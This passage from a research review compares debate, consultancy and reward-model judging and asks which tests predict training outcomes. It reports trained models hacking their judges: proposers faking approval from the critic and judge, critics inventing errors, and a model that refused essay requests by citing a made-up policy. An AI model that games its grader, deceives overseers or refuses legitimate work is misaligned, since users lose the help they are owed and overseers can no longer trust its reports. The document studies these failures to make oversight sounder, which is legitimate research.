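But in the preliminary reinforcement learning runs by Kenton's team mentioned earlier, neither a fixed critic nor a version of debate that allowed draws did better than no critic.

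The two results are compatible if fixed critics help at first and then stop helping. A fixed critic and a fixed judge together amount to another fixed judge, with blind spots of its own. Best-of-10 may stop before the proposer's answers concentrate in those blind spots, while a long training run may continue past that point. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that optimizing the critic may help only once the proposer has begun to exploit the prompted critic. However, Kenton's team report no curves for the fixed critics, so those critics may have been poor from the start. They were also models accessed through an API, and may have differed from the trained critic in ways other than training.

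A further experiment by Kenton's team suggests what limits a critic's progress. They trained a critic on solutions from a fixed model, this time using the true answers, and compared two rewards:

- When the critic earned reward for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well, including on problems it had not seen.
- When it earned reward for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

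So the critic could learn to recognize wrong solutions, but it had trouble persuading the judge of its assessments. The team suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge too rarely changed its verdict. The second task was also harder than a critic's usual task, because the critic had to defend right solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

This makes Elasky's first condition, that the critic must classify answers better than the judge does, harder to use. A developer could train a critic until it easily meets that condition and still gain little, because the gain also depends on how the judge responds to the critic. Elasky's second condition, that the judge checks what the critic says, is harder to measure but may be the harder one to maintain during training.

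### Two answers side by side

Showing the judge two answers at once is the clearest case of a feature that seems to help judging but hurt training. Arnesen's judge was 72% accurate when it read the consultants' speeches for each answer separately and 75% accurate when it read both sets together. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues hoped for a similar benefit in training, since a judge that can see a correct solution should be harder to fool with an incorrect one. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. The proposer learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge marked solutions one at a time.

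But the judges faced different tasks. Arnesen's team assigned the consultants opposing answers, one right and one wrong, so a preference for either was always a judgement about the truth. The proposer that Kenton's team trained made two free attempts at a problem, and often both were right or both were wrong. If 70% of attempts are right and the attempts are independent, one is right and the other wrong in only 42% of pairs. At 90% accuracy, the figure is 18%. (Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figures are probably lower.)

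In all the other pairs, the judge has to choose based on something other than whether the final answer is correct. Suppose both solutions are right and one sounds more confident. A judge that marks them separately and accepts both gives them equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from comparing them, but a judge that must choose gives one a 1 and the other a 0. If it consistently prefers confident writing, training will reinforce confident writing on every such pair. As the proposer improves, pairs of right answers become more common, so more of the reward depends on style. This fits the team's account that pairwise comparison was an efficient way to train towards the judge's preferences, which included much besides correctness.

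Elasky's team ran a judging test that is closer to this training set-up. Two consultants each wrote and defended their own program without seeing the other's, and the judge gave a verdict on each. Moving from one consultant to two raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717 for the larger Qwen pair, which could be chance. For the smaller pair, macro-F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.638, probably a real drop ($p=0.003$). The second consultant therefore showed little sign of a benefit even in judging, and the reversal largely disappears.

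The two experiments are still only loosely comparable, because Elasky's judge could accept or reject both programs, whereas the judge in the Gemini experiment had to prefer one solution. The pairwise training run was also preliminary and held back no problems for validation. A fairer test of side-by-side judging would pair only solutions with different final answers, so that at most one could be right. The experimenter can select such pairs without knowing the correct answer.

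### Shorter steps and shorter critiques

Kenton's team also tried to make solutions easier to check by telling the proposer to write numbered steps, each with a character limit, and penalizing it for breaking the format. A judge that reads one small step at a time ought to make fewer mistakes. In training, however, accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The team suspects that following the format diverted the model's effort from the mathematics.

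That would explain the lower peak, but not obviously the faster decline. A tidy list of steps might make a bad argument look sound, but nobody analysed the transcripts closely enough to tell. The team didn't report whether the format made the untrained judge more accurate, so it isn't known whether the format would have done well on a judging test.

Length limits on critiques are better supported. Without one, the critics in the Gemini runs came to win almost every debate. A penalty proportional to the excess length applied to critiques and rebuttals, but not to the proposer's first answer.

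Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all stopped the critic from dominating in this way, and produced similar training curves and peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy stayed stable. The highest safe limit for this judge may therefore be not far above 150 words. Kenton's team think debate training probably leads players to hack the judge by default when nothing restrains them.

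A test on fixed models would give little reason to limit the length of critiques. Untrained critics have not learned that longer critiques win, so a longer critique may contain more evidence. Judging experiments usually fix the length of speeches to make protocols comparable, and none of the studies here measured how judging accuracy changes when only critique length varies.

A length limit may force the critic to leave out its reasons. The earlier critique of the cubic equation used about 70 words and did not explain why the cubic had only one real root, so the judge had to work it out. There was room for the explanation, which is that the cubic's slope is never negative, so the curve can cross zero only once. If a mistake depended on several earlier steps, the critic would have room only to assert it, and a judge that could not check the assertion would not know whether it was true. Kenton,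 Janzer and colleagues suggest looking for a judge strong enough, or a protocol robust enough, to allow longer critiques.

### Prompts for the judge and prompts for the debaters

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on measured judging accuracy. In Elasky's original prompt, the judge had to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, find a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards accepting it when in doubt. Elasky's team became suspicious of these instructions after reading debates in which the proposer and critic had both been right and the judge overruled them, often with a counterexample it had miscalculated. They removed the instructions and had the judge read the same transcripts again:

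| Larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.661 | 0.746 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| Critic's opening only | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 |

With a simpler judge prompt, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because consultancy improved. The original prompt had led the judge to overrule correct answers when there was no critic. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger 122B judge, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The benefit measured from the same transcripts can therefore range from large to too small for the study to detect, depending on the judge and its prompt.

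No prompt wording suited every judge. For the gpt-oss pair, the simpler prompt lowered the score in all four formats, by 2.4 to 6.9 points. Part of the drop came from formatting, since the share of debate verdicts that the software could read fell from over 99% to 87%.

Kenton's team varied the debaters' prompts, but training removed most of the resulting differences in behavior. One prompt asked the critic to be honest, confirming correct solutions and raising only errors that changed the answer. Another asked for the strongest case against the solution and told the critic never to suggest that it was right. Critics often conceded early in training, but by the end they rarely did, and critics with either prompt attacked and quibbled in the same way. This happened because a critic earns no reward for persuading the judge to accept a solution.

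The team then told the proposer to hide a mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily. One solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". A judging test run at this point would have used a proposer that hardly ever told the truth. But training with the standard judge brought the proposer to about the same peak accuracy as with a normal prompt, with or without a critic. It was apparently easier to win by solving the problem than by defending a deliberate error. Without a critic, the proposer later began to exploit the judge, just as it had with the normal prompt.

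Training did not stop the critic from following every bad instruction. With the weakened judge, the team also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, by attacking right solutions and defending wrong ones. After training, the critic still made up arithmetic errors in right solutions, and the judge still believed them. Defending wrong solutions lowers a critic's reward, but discrediting right ones raises it, so training did not discourage these attacks. Even so, the proposer's accuracy peaked at about the same level as in ordinary debates with that judge.

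Kenton's team call these prompts a mild test. A model that learned to deceive in earlier training might not stop as easily as one that was only following instructions.

A prompt may also influence training by suggesting tactics. The solution prompt printed in the paper describes a critic who will scrutinize the proposer's work and a judge whom the proposer must convince. In the runs without a critic, the proposer learned to invent remarks in which both the critic and the judge approved its solution. It might have learned this tactic later, or not at all, if the prompt hadn't mentioned a critic and a judge.

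The results on judge prompts and debater prompts are therefore consistent. Training can override a debater's prompt, but a frozen judge follows the same prompt throughout training. Wording that only adds random errors to the judge's decisions will mostly slow training down, but if it gives the judge a predictable habit, the proposer can learn to exploit it. For example, a judge that must name a failing input before rejecting a program, and that accepts when in doubt, would reward programs that are hard to test. Elasky's proposers had no opportunity to learn this, and Kenton's team did not train against a second wording of the judge's prompt.

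## Measures that may predict training results better than accuracy

A developer choosing between oversight protocols would like a test on fixed models that predicts how well each protocol trains a model, without having to train under each one. Nobody has yet trained models under enough protocols to validate such a test. Researchers have tried this kind of validation with the reward models used in RLHF. They score several reward models on a fixed test, train a language model with each, and compare the ranking by test score with the ranking by training results.

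### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The usual fixed test for a reward model is a set of response pairs, each with a better and a worse response. The model passes a pair if it scores the better response higher. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first public benchmark of this kind.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick, Li and colleagues tested whether such scores predict training results. They sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and had nine reward models score them. For each reward model, they paired its top-scoring response to every prompt with another response and trained a copy of Llama on those pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' responses.

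| Reward model | Accuracy at picking the correct answer | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| (Llama before training) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61% | 1172 |

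Each Arena score has a margin of error of about ten points. The most accurate reward model trained the best chatbot, but InternLM2-20B was more accurate than the 7B version and trained a clearly worse chatbot. Across all nine reward models, the rank correlation between accuracy and Arena score is only about 0.44.

Accuracy at predicting human preferences was the best predictor of the Arena scores, and Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their evaluations. With nine reward models, however, the 95% confidence interval for such a correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team also compared many combinations of measure and topic, so the highest correlation is likely to be an overestimate.

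RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. This may be partly because the team chose reward models that already did well on it, which left little variation in their RewardBench scores.

Two findings about reward models are useful for designing a test of protocols. A reward model's results on its weakest topics predicted training results better than its average did, probably because a language model can exploit a weakness on any topic. The improvement was small for accuracy, whose correlation peaked at 0.80, but nearly every measure showed the same pattern. Some reward models could also rank whole chatbots in the right order, but this ability had almost no correlation with training results, which depend on comparisons between individual answers.

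### The same accuracy under stronger pressure

DPO learned from responses that Llama had written before training, so the model could not search for the reward model's weaknesses during training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), Wen, Lou and colleagues compared best-of-N with PPO, which allows such a search. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each reward model in turn served as the gold standard, and the other nine served as imperfect substitutes for it.

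Let $G(\pi)$ be the average gold score of model $\pi$. If $\pi$ was optimized against a substitute and $\pi^*$ against the gold standard, the result of each run is

$$\frac{G(\pi)-G(\pi_0)}{G(\pi^*)-G(\pi_0)},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the substitute delivered. The table shows how well several measures predicted this share, as rank correlations.

| Measure of the reward model | Best-of-N | PPO |
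|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Accuracy on mathematics, predicting results on mathematics | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Accuracy on new responses, two per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy on new responses, five per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Accuracy on RewardBench was a worse predictor of PPO results than of best-of-N results. For mathematics, it hardly predicted PPO results at all, perhaps because PPO trains on all topics together and what the model learns on one topic affects the others. Calibration, which may matter when a student learns from fixed labels, was almost useless for predicting PPO results.

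The most predictive test pairs also differed between best-of-N and PPO. They contained a middling response and a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response and a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO pushes the model further, so the reward model spends more of the run comparing good responses. A test set for an oversight protocol should likewise include answers as good as those the model will write late in training.

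They also worked out when accuracy alone would be enough. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus independent random noise, and both follow normal distributions. A model that seeks high scores will then partly select for lucky noise. Solving their equations for the share $d$ of the apparent improvement that is real gives

$$d=\cos^2(\pi A),$$

where $A$ is the reward model's accuracy on random pairs and $\pi$ is the number. At 75% accuracy, half the improvement is real, and at 90% accuracy, about nine tenths is. If errors were always like this, accuracy would determine the result. But some of the reward models fell well off the curve. With one gold standard, the true score barely dropped under heavy selection, while with another it dropped for nearly every substitute, even at similar accuracy.

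### When a less accurate grader trains a better model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) go further in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, claiming that moderately accurate reward models train better language models than highly accurate ones. They used reward models from different stages of training to train small T5 language models to answer factual questions, then graded the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness.

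A serious weakness of the study is that three other reward models graded the language models. Their accuracies were 70%, 78% and 71%, hardly better than those of the best reward models under test, so a language model could have earned a high grade by appealing to the graders' mistakes. The study shows that ranking reward models by accuracy and by training results can give different orders, but it is poor evidence that extra accuracy does harm.

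Accuracy may not always predict training results. Razin and colleagues showed that an accurate reward model can train a model slowly if it gives nearly equal rewards to different responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues more generally that ranking accuracy treats every error as harmful, even though errors differ in how they affect training.

### Judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to RLAIF with a language-model judge. The tasks were general instructions with no answer key, such as writing an essay. The team trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict the 0 to 9 scores given by a large gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b. They then used those judges' scores as rewards to train three small language models for up to 1,200 steps.

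Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, a step called *distillation*. In the table, an agreement of 100 would mean a judge always gave the gold judge's score.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores of the models it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
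| 14B, no reasoning, with a marking guide | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 8B, brief reasoning, distilled | 79.9 | Collapsed more severely than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, medium reasoning, distilled | 86.0 | Better, but below full reasoning |

Agreement with the gold judge predicted training results poorly. The distilled 4B judge and the undistilled 8B judge were almost equally accurate, but training with them produced opposite results. Among judges that did not reason, larger ones led to a higher peak and delayed judge hacking but did not prevent it.

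The very high scores also came from judge hacking. In one example, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change. The trained Llama model refused, invented a platform policy that banned such essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge accepted the invented policy and gave full marks. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy in all of them.

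This strategy also fooled GPT-4.1 when it judged Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5.

Distillation may have produced this result by giving the small judge the same blind spots as the gold judge. Outputs that exploited the small judge would then have exploited the gold judge too. If so, the study shows only which judge trained a model that the gold judge rated highly, not which trained the most useful model. Testing a predictor requires a measure of quality that the trained model can't exploit, such as hidden program tests or a mathematical answer key.

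### What carries over to debate

These results apply most directly to a judge working alone, because a frozen judge and a reward model do the same job. In debate, the critic is part of the grader, and it changes during training. A test on fixed models can therefore miss both improvements in the critic and new tricks by the proposer.

The warning that similar accuracy can lead to different training results should also apply to oversight protocols, as should the advice on testing weak topics and good answers. The correlations probably won't hold there, because they come from particular reward models and training methods.

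A comparable study of protocols would also need more than the four that Wells's team compared. A measure with no predictive value would put four protocols in the right order by chance one time in 24, and distinguishing a correlation of 0.6 from zero takes about eleven protocols. Researchers could reach that number by varying the word limit, the number of turns and the judge's prompt.

### The agent score difference

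Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure designed for comparing protocols. They ask how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on a two-answer question, with the model defending the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other. Let $p_R$ and $p_W$ be the probabilities that the judge gives to the defended answer in the two runs. The *agent score difference* (ASD) is

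$$\text{ASD}=\log p_R-\log p_W.$$

The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate runs. A gullible judge might give 0.9 to whichever answer the model defends.

The example below compares two protocols for a model that chooses the right answer 90% of the time. Under the first protocol, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call OpenTrust, the judge believes whatever the model says. The figures for the second are invented.

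| | OpenTrust | Critical protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability for a defended right answer | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Judge's probability for a defended wrong answer | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Judging accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| ASD | 0 | 2.2 |

For judging accuracy, the probabilities represent acceptance rates. OpenTrust's accuracy comes entirely from the model's current honesty, and it gives the model no incentive to stay honest, whereas the critical protocol penalizes lying.

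In their experiments, the team used squared errors in place of logarithms to avoid infinite values. Their formula then simplifies to

$$\text{ASD}=2\,(p_R-p_W).$$

With acceptance rates in place of probabilities, the squared version of ASD is twice Youden's $J$. The squared and logarithmic versions can rank judges differently. A judge with $p_R=0.8$ and $p_W=0.6$ has a logarithmic ASD of 0.29, and a harsher judge with $p_R=0.2$ and $p_W=0.1$ has 0.69, but the gap $p_R-p_W$ is larger for the first judge. The reward in debate training is usually the share of the judge's votes that are favourable, so the squared version is the better match.

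If two copies of a model debate simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, and $p_W=1-p_R$. ASD then adds no information about debate beyond the judge's score. Its advantage is that experimenters can compare debate with single-speaker protocols on the same scale, without having to decide how often a consultant lies.

The team tried it on 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the five debaters were versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, some with a calculator.

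| Protocol | ASD | $p_R-p_W$ |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

Debate came first, and the number of turns made no significant difference. The team concludes that talking to the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. The prompts may also have contributed, because the consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their answer or arguments were correct, while the single arguments came from models with the debaters' prompt.

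Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also report that ASD rose with the debaters' skill, measured by the score each debater would expect to earn. In simultaneous debate, part of this relationship follows from the definitions, because both figures are calculated from the same judge probability. If the judge's probability for the right answer rises from 0.8 to 0.9, ASD rises from 1.2 to 1.6 and the expected score from −0.36 to −0.29, even if nothing else about the debater has changed. The trend is therefore weak evidence that debate will keep working as models improve.

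They suggest that future work look at the worst ASD as well as the average. Suppose the ASD is 0.8 on four fifths of the questions and −0.4 on the rest. The average is positive, at 0.56, but training would reward the wrong answer on a fifth of the questions.

### Letting the model choose its side

In an ASD test, the experimenter supplies the wrong answers. Some will be answers the model would never give, and it may defend them badly. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used the model's own mistakes in their *open-role test*. They asked the model each question directly, then looked only at debates and consultancies in which it had defended the answer it chose. They needed no new transcripts because they had already run every question with both assignments.

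How often the judge accepts the model's right and wrong choices may predict training results better than accuracy does. In open consultancy, the judge accepted both about equally often. In open debate, it accepted somewhat fewer right choices and far fewer wrong ones than in consultancy.

On tasks with a hidden article, judging accuracy favoured open consultancy, even though open debate was better at catching wrong choices. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model chooses correctly 85% of the time:

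| | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices accepted | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong choices accepted | 95% | 45% |
| Judging accuracy | 81.5% | 80.5% |
| Youden's $J$ | 0 | 0.40 |

Consultancy wins on accuracy because the model is usually right and the judge usually agrees. As a reward, its verdicts are worthless.

The two tests can give different values for the same protocol. In Arnesen's debates, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 0.54 for assigned answers and 0.48 for those the untrained debater would have chosen. The debater's own mistakes were a little harder to catch than wrong answers in general.

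Like MCC, the open-role test can mislead because it pools different questions. The model makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, so a judge could pass the test by accepting fewer answers whenever a question looks difficult. Sampling many answers to each question, as Arcadia Alignment did for best-of-N, and computing the gap within each question would help fix this. The test can also include too few mistakes for a precise estimate. Kenton's team used 128 questions per task, so a model that was right 90% of the time would make only about 13 errors, and the measured acceptance rate for those errors could easily be off by 25 percentage points.

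### Five candidates compared

| Measure | What it adds to judging accuracy | Measurable before training? | Shown to predict a trained model's quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent score difference | How much more a right answer earns than a wrong one | Yes | No |
| Open-role test | How the judge treats mistakes the model actually makes | Yes | No |
| Trend with stronger debaters | Whether verdicts improve or worsen with skill | Partly, using other models | No |
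| Share of wrong answers accepted | The errors that training can multiply | Yes, for existing kinds of mistake | Only in a test of a noisy answer checker |
| Speed at which the judge's reliability declines | How long the reward stays useful | No, it needs a pilot run | No, and two debate studies conflict |

**The change in judging accuracy as debaters get stronger** has the best record of predicting judging accuracy after training, since Arnesen's results followed the same pattern as Khan's earlier results on QuALITY. But this evidence covers only judges' verdicts, not models that write their own answers.

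The trend is also weaker outside reading comprehension. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters and gave each separate Elo ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Every debater did better with the right answer, but on tasks without a hidden article, this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. The study also compared different models rather than stages of one model's training. A larger model usually knows more, whereas a model trained on debate may only have learned to sound more confident.

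**The share of wrong answers accepted** has some experimental support from Rad's programming runs, where accepting wrong answers did slightly more harm than rejecting right ones. It needs to be used with another measure, because a judge that rejects everything accepts no wrong answers.

The average acceptance rate for wrong answers can also be misleading. In the earlier example, judge X accepts 13.6% of all wrong answers and judge Y accepts 30%, yet under strong pressure Y trains the better model. It is more useful to compare a judge's acceptance rate for the kind of wrong answer it handles worst with its acceptance rate for right answers. The finding about weak topics from Frick's team is consistent with this. However, it is hard to decide in advance how to divide wrong answers into kinds.

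**The speed of decline** comes closest to measuring what goes wrong in training. It tracked the proposer's accuracy in the Gemini runs but not in Wells's longer debates, perhaps because Wells's judge erred mainly by rejecting right answers. A pilot run should therefore record acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, on questions with known answers.

One measure that needs no answer key could be how fast the judge's reward rises during training. Liu and colleagues found that models reached high rewards sooner with the brief-reasoning judge than with the medium one, and that hacking was also worse. But reward also rises quickly when a model learns quickly, so this measure can't distinguish a good protocol from an easily fooled judge.

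### Strategies that appear late in training

Any measure taken on fixed models can miss strategies that the models haven't discovered yet. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge this for ASD, which relies on a model's ability to act dishonestly when prompted. A model prompted to lie defends a wrong answer, but it doesn't normally invent a usage policy or write the verdict in the judge's place.

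Pilot runs can partly predict training results, but they have to be long. In training with Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges, gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then jumped, apparently when the models learned the refusal strategy. A 500-step pilot would probably have missed the jump.

Another response is to search for exploits before training. Best-of-N and prompt optimization both do this to some extent. A developer could also train a small model against the protocol solely to deceive it. The refusal strategy came from an 8-billion-parameter model and worked on much stronger judges, so a small model can find weaknesses that matter. A more capable model might still find exploits that the small one misses.

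Developers can also reuse exploits from earlier runs. The refusal strategy worked on judges from two model families, with different prompts and scoring formats, so outputs from one failed run could serve as test cases for the next protocol. Before training, developers could easily measure how often the new judge accepts them. This would only catch weaknesses that someone had already found, and a known weakness is not always easy to fix. Liu's team rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to describe the refusal strategy, and the strategy still worked.
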